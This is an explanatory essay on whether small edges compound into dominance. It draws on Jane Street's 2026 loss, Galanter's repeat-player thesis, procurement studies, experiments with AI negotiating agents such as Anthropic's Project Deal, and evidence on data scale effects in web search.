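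Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month since 2016. It was still up more than $40 billion for the year, so it must have made more than $55 billion by the end of June and then lost over a quarter of that in a month. A firm that made its money only from millions of small, independent trades would almost never have such a month.

Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, first linked the whole loss to the firm's exposure to one hedge fund, Situational Awareness. The fund, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had borrowed money to make large bets on AI-related shares. The next day, Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, reported that the firm's stake in the fund caused only part of the loss and that losing bets on Asian shares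 also contributed. The later account seems better supported. Jane Street said that the fund's fall had left the firm's stake flat for the year. The stake therefore lost in July roughly what it had gained by June, and it contributed almost nothing to the $40 billion.

Jane Street's losses came largely from the same set of trades that had done especially well in the second quarter, according to an internal memo described in 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. So some of the spring's record revenue came from large positions that happened to be rising, and the firm lost part of it when they fell. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, wrote in a note to staff that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever." Batty had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but nothing else made public contradicts the claim.

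Both firms seem to have hit a limit on how much money a small edge can use. Renaissance's best strategy could take no more, so the firm paid out the surplus. Jane Street kept more of its surplus and put it into stakes and longer-term positions, which can absorb billions but are few, large and correlated. Its small edge is still profitable, but the profits are compounding in these investments, which carry different risks.

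Those risks were much worse for Situational Awareness. Near the end of June, the fund held about $11 billion of Micron and SanDisk, two memory-chip makers, or around a quarter of its net assets, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). In July, Micron fell 29% and SanDisk 47%. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, Griffin's hedge fund firm, at a discount of about 10%. Citadel's main fund had been up about 0.45% for the month before the deal and ended July up 5.9%. Much as in August 2007, those who could still buy when others had to sell made the money. Citadel needed enough spare capital and the speed to use it, but it didn't need a better forecast than anyone else's.

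### When impact becomes a source of profit

The Indian strategy at the centre of the Millennium lawsuit also drew regulators' attention. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. In an interim order, it barred four of the firm's companies from the country's securities markets and seized ₹4,844 crore, or about $570 million, in what it called unlawful gains. SEBI calculated that Jane Street had made about $4.3 billion in India between January 2023 and March 2025.

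SEBI's main example was January 17, 2024. SEBI said Jane Street bought more than $500 million of bank shares and futures that morning, which pushed the index up, while using options to build a far larger bet that the index would fall. Later that day the firm sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

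Market impact is normally a cost, and it is the main thing that keeps a trading edge small. If SEBI is right, Jane Street profited from its market impact by placing orders in one market that were big enough to move a price on which its much larger bet in another market depended. That kind of edge improves as the trades get larger, and it comes from power over prices rather than more accurate predictions of them.

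Jane Street rejects this. It says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, trading on a gap between the index price implied by options and the price of the underlying shares. Such trades help close the gap, but they involve buying one thing and selling the other, so in a list of orders they can look like manipulation. On January 17 the options position was about seven times as large as the share purchases, and the dispute is largely about whether the position was too large for those purchases to be the other half of an arbitrage.

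SEBI, India's market regulator, found that 91% of individual traders in equity derivatives lost money in the year to March 2025. Most would have lost whether or not anyone manipulated the index, because they traded frequently against professionals and paid transaction costs.

Jane Street put the disputed money into an escrow account within two weeks, and SEBI lifted the trading ban later in July 2025. In September the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. The tribunal had not decided the case by late 2025. The order deprived Jane Street of a profitable strategy and greatly embarrassed it, but its worldwide revenue still nearly doubled that year.

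## Do repeat players pull ahead in litigation, procurement and negotiation?

Many organisations make similar decisions for years, such as an insurer settling claims, a builder bidding for road contracts, or a retailer haggling with suppliers. A *repeat player* is a party that faces the same kind of dispute or deal many times, against opponents who face it once. An insurer handles many injury claims, for example, while an injured driver who sues it may never sue anyone again. If that experience gives the insurer an edge, most of the money it gains comes from claimants rather than rival insurers, which makes it harder for one insurer to become dominant through that edge.

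### Playing for the next case

The term "repeat player" comes from the legal scholar Marc Galanter. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), he contrasted repeat players such as insurers, prosecutors and lenders with "one-shotters" such as divorcing spouses, accident victims and criminal defendants. Besides litigating often, the ideal repeat player has little at stake in any single case and enough money to pursue its long-run interests. Experience alone gives little advantage, and he thought the most common repeat player was the destitute alcoholic, who gains almost nothing from it.

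A well-resourced repeat player can write the contract before any dispute arises. It keeps specialists on hand, so each new case costs little to start, and it gets to know the people who run the courts. Galanter quotes an observer of one small claims court who said the clerk scheduled the big creditors' cases for their convenience and tended to believe their side because he knew the man presenting it.

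A repeat player can also risk losing individual cases because its results average out over many. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 if it succeeds and has an even chance of success. An injured driver with no savings may well prefer a certain $35,000 to that risk. An insurer that fought thousands of such claims would pay about $50,000 per claim on average, plus legal costs, so settling at $35,000 saves it an average of at least $15,000 per claim. Galanter cites studies of car accidents in which insurers underpaid large claims, as this reasoning predicts, but overpaid small ones, partly because fighting a small claim costs more than it saves.

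These gains are additive, but precedent could make them build on each other, because a court's ruling in one case can affect the outcome of later ones. Galanter distinguishes the money won or lost in a case from the case's effect on the rules. A one-shotter cares only about the money. A repeat player can settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts it, since a settlement usually sets no precedent, and fight those likely to produce a rule that helps it. Over time, precedents should come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

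Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 similar claims a year and pays $10,000 on each. A ruling that cuts the average payment by 2% would save it $200,000 every year but cost each claimant only $200. To win such a ruling, the insurer could sensibly spend $50,000 on a single $10,000 claim, which no claimant could sensibly match. Galanter describes American carmakers doing something similar in disputes with their dealers. Few of the cases threatened serious losses, but the carmakers wanted the courts to interpret a new law on fair dealing in a way that would guide their staff, and they could afford to litigate until the courts did.

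Galanter called these ideas speculative and pointed out several weaknesses. Only a small fraction of litigation involves disagreement about the rules. Lawyers for accident victims share information about settlements, so a settlement can work a bit like a precedent. Companies don't always act in their own interests. Insurers sometimes take large cases to trial when settling would be cheaper, because a big settlement could damage the career of whoever approved it. And a one-shotter with money and a grudge can threaten to fight to the end, since they have no future relationship to protect.

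A bigger problem for the argument that advantages compound is that anyone can use a precedent. If one insurer wins a ruling that cuts payments by 2%, every other insurer can rely on it the next day. The ruling moves money from claimants to insurers, perhaps for decades, but it doesn't help the insurer that paid for the case grow faster than its competitors. If anything, the competitors come out slightly ahead, because they had no legal fees. So litigation can entrench an industry's advantage over its customers without concentrating the industry.

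### Who wins in court

Researchers have mostly tested Galanter's thesis by comparing how often different kinds of parties win appeals. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, examined a random sample of published decisions from the US courts of appeals between 1925 and 1988. They lacked information on each party's wealth and experience, so they assumed that governments are usually stronger than businesses, and businesses stronger than individuals.

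Plain win rates would be misleading here because these courts upheld 72% of the decisions they reviewed. A party with no advantage would win about 68% of its cases if it were defending in nine out of ten, but only 32% if it were appealing in nine out of ten. Researchers therefore use net advantage, which is a party's success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. A party that wins 35% of its own appeals, and whose opponents win 25% of theirs, has a net advantage of 10 points.

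The table gives net advantages from earlier studies that Songer and colleagues collected.

| Court | National government | Big business | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state supreme courts | – | +6.4 | −1.5 |
| US courts of appeals | +45.1 | +5.9 | −18.2 |
| US Supreme Court | +35.9 | −19.3 | −17.4 |
| Canadian Supreme Court | +20.4 | +15.0 | −9.6 |
| Philippine Supreme Court | −10.8 (all levels of government) | – | +13.7 |

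The federal government has by far the largest advantage in American courts, and it doesn't reinvest its winnings in a business. Companies have a much smaller advantage. In the state supreme courts, stronger parties beat weaker ones by an average of only about 5 points. In the US Supreme Court, big business did worse than individuals. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, a study of that court over 36 years, found that richer litigants did not consistently do better, and that changes in the justices' ideology mattered more.

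Songer and colleagues found that the stronger parties' advantage was "remarkably consistent over time" across 64 years, which included the pro-business courts of the 1920s and the liberal courts of the 1960s. If favourable precedents had accumulated and made each later case easier to win, the advantage should have grown. Its stability is only weak evidence against compounding, though, because opponents may stop bringing certain cases once the law has turned against them, and those missing cases don't affect win rates.

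It's also unclear how much of the advantage comes from repetition. Szmer and Songer's *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* combined case data with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges, and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently improve their clients' chances. A rich one-shotter could hire the same lawyers. In Taiwan, Chen, Huang and Lin's *Party Capability versus Court Preference* found that the supreme court's choice of which appeals to hear also played an important part. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary written for the anniversary of Galanter's article, argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead in court.

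### The cases that never reach a judge

This doubt arises mainly because the parties choose which disputes a court decides. Suppose an insurer faces 100 claims and would lose 60 of them at trial. If it settles the 50 it is surest to lose, it wins 40 of the remaining 50, a success rate of 80%. An identical insurer that settled nothing would win 40%. The first insurer is no better in court, and whether it saved money depends on what it paid in the settlements, which are usually confidential.

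The US government is similarly selective. In the figures Galanter cites, the Solicitor General, who represents it in the Supreme Court, approved appeals in only a tenth of the cases the government had lost and could have appealed. Its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds or so that appellants in that court generally won. Its advantage was larger when others appealed, as it won 56% of those cases, while respondents in general won only about a third.

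The selection of cases for trial can also hide an advantage. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that if both sides judge their chances equally well and have the same amount at stake, they will settle the clear cases and try only the close ones. Win rates at trial then tend towards 50%, even if the law strongly favours one side. A party with a 5-point advantage at trial could therefore have a much larger advantage in settlements, or none.

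To measure an edge in litigation properly, researchers would need data on every settlement and something close to random assignment of similar claims to experienced and inexperienced parties. Public procurement comes closer to random assignment because firms can win or lose a contract by a tiny margin.

### Winning a contract by luck

When a government buys something by auction, the winning bid may be only slightly lower than the next one. The two firms are then likely to be very similar, so if the winner is much larger five years later, winning probably helped cause the difference.

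Hvide and Meling (2023) used this method in Norway in *Do Temporary Demand Shocks Have Long-Term Effects for Startups?* Their data covered more than 10,000 auctions held by the public roads administration, and they focused on those decided by lowest price alone. The average contract took about a year and made up about a quarter of a winning start-up's annual sales. Several years after the work ended, start-ups that had won still had about 20% higher sales and employment than those that had narrowly lost, and they were more profitable. About half of the contract's value carried over into long-term sales. Hvide and Meling think the winners probably learned by doing the work.

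The Norwegian results show no such effects for mature firms. A win that makes a firm 20% larger raises its size only once, and the firm would need about 25 such gains in a row to raise its share from 1% to 50%. The results suggest that these gains stop once a firm is established. The gains help young firms catch up, which if anything works against concentration.

Ferraz, Finan and Szerman (2015), in *Procuring Firm Growth*, studied every formal firm in Brazil and every federal procurement contract from 2004 to 2010. They compared firms that won contracts with firms that bid and lost. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points over that quarter, and 93% of the new hires had been unemployed or working informally. The effects lasted well beyond the contracts, partly because winners later entered and won more auctions and moved into other markets.

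In a later version of the study, Ferraz reports that public contracts did not crowd out private sales and that firms did not become dependent on government work. It focuses on small and medium firms that had been short of customers. A large firm with plenty of customers may gain much less, as in Norway. But contracts can also help firms that are already dominant. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, describes another Brazilian study in which government contracts reinforced large employers' power over wages in places with few other employers.

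These studies measure the value of winning contracts, not of bidding slightly better. Suppose better bidding raises a firm's chance of winning at least one contract in a quarter from 50% to 55%. By the first Brazilian estimate, this adds about 0.11 percentage points to its growth each quarter, or 0.44 a year. Even if that extra growth never faded, the firm would need about 1,000 years to go from a 1% market share to 50%. This calculation is rough because it leaves out any profit from the better bids themselves, but that profit would have to be large to shorten the time much.

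### One office, four markets

Bargaining is easier to test than litigation or procurement because researchers can now randomly assign people AI agents to negotiate for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real people and real goods.

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then advertised the goods, made offers and closed deals in the company's messaging system, with no human involvement until the trading was over.

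Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this comparison. They exchanged goods in person for only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

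Anthropic compared the models on 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. If the models were equal, differences this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. The average price was $20.05, so the advantage was roughly 13% of the price for sellers and 12% for buyers. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

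The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results when ranking them without knowing which was which. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

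Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices, and nearly all of the advantage disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for those. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

The price differences may somewhat overstate Opus's advantage. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the deals, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding keener buyers. The participants were also volunteers trading among colleagues, and people who bargain for a living might have given their agents better instructions. Random assignment still makes this much stronger evidence of an advantage than any comparison of win rates in court.

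The edge was large as a percentage but tiny in dollars. The average participant took part in about five deals in the real run, so at these rates a better agent would have been worth around $14 in total. Nobody used the savings to buy more goods for resale, so the gains couldn't compound.

### Strong models that bargain badly

A year earlier, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property, using models that are now old. Its baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, and it then replaced one copy with a weaker model. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them received 14% less. Weaker buyers paid about 2% more. A good model therefore mattered much more to sellers than to buyers, whereas in Project Deal it mattered about equally to both.

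Stronger models don't always bargain better, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, put 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations against a simulated opponent. Nearly all the models closed a deal almost every time one was possible, but the share of the available gain they captured varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% and its successor, Opus 4.7, captured 66%. The older GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, half as much as a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining ground with each offer.

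Zhang and colleagues also had seven models run a small trading business in which cash carried over from one deal to the next. The best five finished with between $380 and $443, while GPT-4o-mini averaged about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its attempts. The gains were additive, although Zhang and colleagues describe the winners' balances as compounding. In their formula, each period's cash is the previous period's cash plus profit minus running costs. The profit doesn't depend on how much cash the business has, though having cash does protect it from bankruptcy.

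*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents selling a car got worse deals when they were told the buyer's priorities, information that would be expected to help a skilled negotiator. The agents negotiated over terms including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and in some negotiations one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list and used it to work out what the other side cared about. But informing the seller lowered the seller's result by 0.044 and raised the buyer's by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal.

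The sellers tended to use the information to please the buyer, conceding on things the buyer wanted without asking for anything of similar value in return. The final price depended much more on the first number anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer. This requirement didn't make the deals more efficient, and it led to more failed negotiations among informed agents.

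That experiment used Qwen3 and was repeated on DeepSeek-R1, but *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In all five, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the gain. When only the seller was informed, Opus 4.7 buyers gained 0.41 more than sellers, roughly a 70–30 split if the two sides' gains add up to 1.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that did use private knowledge of the other side's limits to set their opening offers and take more of the gain. So the failure to exploit such knowledge isn't universal, and developers could probably train it away, since bargaining produces a score that a model can learn to improve. For now, though, a firm with far more data about its customers than they have about the firm can't assume that an AI agent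 will turn the data into better prices.

Simple settings, such as how patient an agent is told to be, may matter more than any of this. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analysed 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who knew more about demand. The company that made a model was a better predictor of who would gain than the model's capability. The level of patience in each agent's instructions had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the gain, accounting for 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain. An instruction to be patient is very easy to copy, so an advantage based on one probably won't last long. Waiting also destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, because the agents took about three rounds to agree when theory recommended 1.25.

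### Turning a better price into growth

Suppose a wholesaler negotiates slightly better than its rivals and so earns an extra 1% each time it buys and resells its stock. If it turns over its whole capital every month and reinvests the extra gains, its capital grows by an extra 1.01¹² − 1, or 12.7%, a year. If the owners withdraw those gains instead, they get 12% of the original capital a year and the business stays the same size.

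For someone who makes the deal once, the 1% is a one-off saving. A family that bargains 1% off a $400,000 house saves $4,000, but it won't soon buy another house and repeat the saving.

An extra 1% per turnover multiplies the ratio of the firm's share to its rivals' combined share by 1.01 each time. The firm therefore needs 462 turnovers to go from a 1% share to a 50% share, however long each turnover takes.

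| Turnovers of capital a year | Extra growth a year | Years from a 1% share to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 462 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 115 |
| 12 | 12.7% | 38 |
| 52 | 68% | 9 |

Norwegian road contracts last about a year, so they belong in the top row. A three-year lawsuit would be slower still. Only businesses that buy and sell goods quickly get near the bottom of the table.

Even a wholesaler that negotiates 1% lower prices from its suppliers can't simply reinvest the gain, because selling twice as much requires twice as many orders. It could attract them by cutting its own prices by 1%, but that would give its whole edge to its customers. A smaller cut would preserve some of the extra profit per sale but attract fewer orders. The extra profit also comes from its suppliers, and a supplier that keeps having to accept lower prices will eventually sell to someone else.

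The Project Deal figures show how strong these brakes must be. Someone who bought and resold goods through Opus instead of Haiku would gain about $5.13 on a $20 item, or about a quarter of its price. At that rate, a dealer could go from 1% of a market to half of it in about 20 turnovers, or less than two years at one turnover a month. In practice, the other dealers would notice they were losing business and could start using Opus too.

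### Walking away, joining together and equal agents

Having an alternative limits how much someone can lose to a better negotiator. Suppose a lamp is worth $30 to a buyer and $10 to its owner. Without alternatives, they could settle on any price in between, and a strong agent for the seller might get close to $30. If another shop sells the same lamp for $18, the buyer won't pay more than that, however skilled the seller's agent is. Bargaining skill can then affect the price only within an $8 range, instead of a $20 one.

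Recent models are good at walking away when they should. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal when no price was acceptable to both sides. Weaker models are riskier. In 2025 simulations by Zhu and colleagues, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Agents also bargained less hard with larger budgets, and some revealed the budget to the seller, who then raised the price to match. Users may well get a better deal by giving an agent a limit below their real one.

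Walking away works only if people can tell that the offer is poor, and the Haiku users in Project Deal rated their deals as fair. Someone who sees only their own deal has little to compare it with. Getting quotes from several sellers, or finding out what other people paid, would help them judge it.

People can also bargain as a group. Galanter suggested that weaker parties could become repeat players themselves by organising. A union that negotiates a contract every three years builds up the experience, staff and reputation that a single employee lacks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI agents could make this much easier by comparing the small print in contracts, finding people with the same grievance, and coordinating complaints or a switch to another provider.

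But many online platforms forbid automated access, so they can shut such agents out. Pattison and colleagues cite a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity as a sign of an emerging standard that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose instead that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only as far as necessary to prevent a specific harm. Without such a rule, the stronger party may be able to decide whether the weaker one can bring any help.

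A more direct remedy is to give both sides equally good agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could provide these agents itself or subsidise private ones. The paper warns that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. It also asks how the law could help people who lose out because their agent is worse. Existing law handles this poorly, because the harm can build up from many small disadvantages with no single wrongful act to sue over.

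Project Deal suggests that giving both sides equally good agents would help a lot, since the price gap it measured came from the difference between the two models. But a large retailer could still run thousands of agents to test how low each supplier will go, while a small shop runs one. Equally good agents also wouldn't change what each side has at stake. The injured driver would still have only one claim, and might still prefer a guaranteed $35,000 to a 50% chance of $100,000.

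## When does winning make the next win easier?

An advantage is *self-reinforcing* if winning now makes the next win more likely or larger. For example, every driver who uses Google Maps supplies traffic data, which improves the app's predictions and so attracts more drivers. By contrast, winning a lawsuit does little to help an insurer beat other insurers, because they can all cite the same precedent. If an advantage reinforces itself strongly enough, a small early lead can grow instead of fading. People make this argument most often about online platforms, and the best evidence comes from search engines.

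### Four loops

A service has a *network effect* when it becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Suppose 60 of your 100 friends use one messaging app and the other 40 use another. If you'll install only one, you'll probably pick the first, which makes it a better choice for the next person too. In an online marketplace, the effect runs between two groups, because buyers and sellers attract each other.

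The Google Maps loop is a case of learning from user data. Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two kinds of such learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. In across-user learning, data from each customer improves the product for everyone, as with traffic predictions. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as with a Nest thermostat that learns when a family likes the heating on.

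Learning by doing lowers a producer's costs as its total output grows, as early aircraft makers found. If every doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by 20%, a firm that has made eight times as many units as its rival can make the next one for about half its rival's cost.

A bigger firm also gets more out of the same investment. An improvement that costs $20 million and adds 1% to revenue pays for itself in about ten weeks at a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue, but takes 20 years at a firm with $100 million. The bigger firm can therefore afford improvements that its smaller rival can't, and can reinvest the proceeds in more of them.

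Some of these loops are easier for rivals to get around than others. Rivals can hire an experienced engineer or copy a useful feature, but they can't copy a network of friends.

### Lock-in from a few early customers

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how such loops can turn luck into dominance. His working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, uses the example of an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else uses it too. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first day could have determined which side became the standard.

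*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also values a technology more if more people already use it. While A and B have similar numbers of users, people follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises and falls at random. If the lead grows large enough, everyone chooses A from then on, including people who naturally prefer B.

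Now give A a small edge, so that 50.75% of people naturally prefer it. Let *k* be the lead at which the market locks in. The formula for gambler's ruin, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this case, gives A's chance of taking the market from an even start as

1 / (1 + (0.4925/0.5075)^*k*).

If a lead of 10 users is enough to lock in the market, A wins only 57% of the time. If it takes a lead of 100, A wins 95% of the time. A small edge therefore matters less, relative to luck, when a market locks in quickly. With the threshold at 10, if B happens to get five users ahead, A's chance of winning falls to 31% even though more people prefer A.

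Arthur's favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor arranged to stop the typing bars of early typewriters from jamming. Arthur called it "manifestly inefficient" and cited a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, later disputed the evidence for Dvorak. QWERTY may therefore be a poor example of a market stuck with the worse product, but the model requires only that such an outcome be possible.

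Two assumptions in Arthur's model matter a lot for platforms. The first is that nobody owns technology A or B, so nobody can cut prices to win early users. The second is that the benefit of extra users never levels off. Arthur noted that if it does, the two technologies can share the market.

### When a leader's gap widens

Firms do own their products, and they can charge less now to gain experience that helps them later. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modelled two firms that learn by doing and compete on price for one buyer after another. They call it *increasing dominance* when the leader is more likely than its rival to make the next sale, and *increasing increasing dominance* when that chance grows with its lead.

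Both hold if the firms care either very little or very much about future profits. Firms that ignore the future set prices by current costs, and the leader's costs are lower. For firms that care a moderate amount, Cabral and Riordan found examples where neither holds and the leader is not the favourite for the next sale. They also found that when dominance reinforces itself in the stronger sense, the firms would earn more if neither could learn at all. The experience from each sale is so valuable that both firms cut prices to get it, and buyers receive much of the benefit.

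Leaving prices aside, a simple comparison determines whether a leader pulls away. Let *n* be the number of customers a firm serves this year, and *a* the improvement that one more customer brings. The leader's gap widens when

*a*(leader) × *n*(leader) > *a*(rival) × *n*(rival),

and closes when the inequality runs the other way. The leader has more customers, but it has usually learned the easy lessons already, so each new customer teaches it less. Take a leader with nine times its rival's accumulated data and nine times its customers.

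| How learning slows down | What happens to the leader's gap |
|---|---|
| It doesn't, so every customer adds the same improvement | It widens every year |
| Every doubling of data adds the same improvement | It stays the same |
| Learning stops after a certain amount of data | It closes once the leader reaches that amount, if the rival keeps some customers |

In the middle case, both products keep improving and the leader stays exactly as far ahead. As with shares of wealth, only the difference in growth rates matters, so a rival whose data grows by a larger percentage each year will eventually catch up.

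Hagiu and Wright's main model includes prices. Two firms compete for the same customers year after year, and whichever offers the better deal gets all of them. A firm that wins once keeps winning, because its product improves while its rival's doesn't. But the firm that starts with more data doesn't necessarily win.

Suppose the leader has learned all it can, and its learning is worth $10 a year to each customer. A newcomer's learning is worth nothing in the first year, then rises by $3 a year until it reaches $12. Hagiu and Wright's formula compares the two streams over all future years, with later years counting for less. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the newcomer's stream is equivalent to a steady $9.29 a year, and the leader keeps every customer. If it is worth 95 cents, the equivalent is $10.57, and the newcomer takes the whole market, though it has to sell below cost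 until its product catches up. So an entrant with a better way of learning and patient investors can beat a large head start in data.

In this version of the model, unlike in Arthur's, the firm that creates more value in the long run always wins, because the firms pay customers to take the future into account. That result can fail when customers care which firm others will choose, since they may stay with the leader because they expect everyone else to. Across-user and within-user learning together are enough to cause this, and Hagiu and Wright think the combination probably gives Google a real network effect in search, even though switching to Bing costs nothing.

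### Does more data make a better search engine?

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. It learns something about which pages people wanted from every search and click, and a rival with a tenth of the users gets a tenth of the information. Competition authorities have argued that this keeps rivals behind. Google replies that extra data soon stops helping.

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, tested this with browser logs covering hundreds of billions of searches on two large search engines. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing. They judged quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click. Common queries had much higher rates than rare ones, but they may simply be easier to answer. So the team followed about 18,000 queries that were new or nearly new and later became moderately popular. Over the first thousand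 clicks, their click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points, from around 70%.

A gain of two percentage points from user data may matter more than it seems to. He et al. give the example of an entrant that could reach 60% without any user data. Engines would then compete within a range of about 10 points, and the gain from data would cover 20–30% of it.

In April 2020, a small German search engine called Cliqz ran a cleaner test for Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), reported in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only how much of its user data the algorithm could use, from 0.1% to 100%. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for 493 queries, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing where they came from.

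For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once the algorithm had about 20% of the data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when the algorithm had all of Cliqz's data. Each of these queries came up about once a week in Cliqz's records, but together they made up 74% of searches. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

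Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's logs to follow 43,991 new queries for a year. They found that each doubling of the data added nearly the same improvement, as in the middle row of the table above. They estimate that if Bing had Google's data as well as its own, the share of searches in which people click the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

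The doubling rule also explains why rare queries are the exception. Going from one search to two improves the results as much as going from one million to two million. Every search engine has plenty of data on "weather", so a leader's extra data on it barely helps. But if one engine has handled a query twice and another has handled it 20 times, they are more than three doublings apart. Search engines get many rare queries. On Bing, about 39% of searches are for queries that people enter fewer than 100 times a year.

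Search engines can partly get around this by recognising that different words mean the same thing. He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by what the searcher seemed to want, and found about a tenth as many distinct wants. But finding those links also takes data, which small engines have less of. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found a further advantage to having more data about each user, which helped Yahoo's search engine learn faster from all of them.

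The data loop is real and seems to have hurt Cliqz badly. It is much weaker for Bing, which is already big enough to have gained most of the improvement that user data can bring.

### Why people stay with Google

Better results help a search engine grow only if people notice and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in the spring of 2024. They recruited Americans from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google.

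Some Google users had to choose a search engine and were given instructions on how to switch. Most of these users had little recent experience of Bing, and only 1.2% picked it. Their choice is therefore weaker evidence that people prefer Google than it appears.

Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and 58% did. When the researchers then asked them to choose again, without payment, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of the stayers who were later surveyed said Bing was better than they had expected. People's preferences varied widely. An offer of $1 was enough to bring Bing's share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%.

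A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Asked why, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

The extension also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some people, so that the worst came first. They rated the results lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The true effect might be as large as 9 points, but even that is a modest response to a change far bigger than any Google's extra data would make.

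Allcott and colleagues then built these responses into a model of American desktop search, with Google and Bing as the only choices.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
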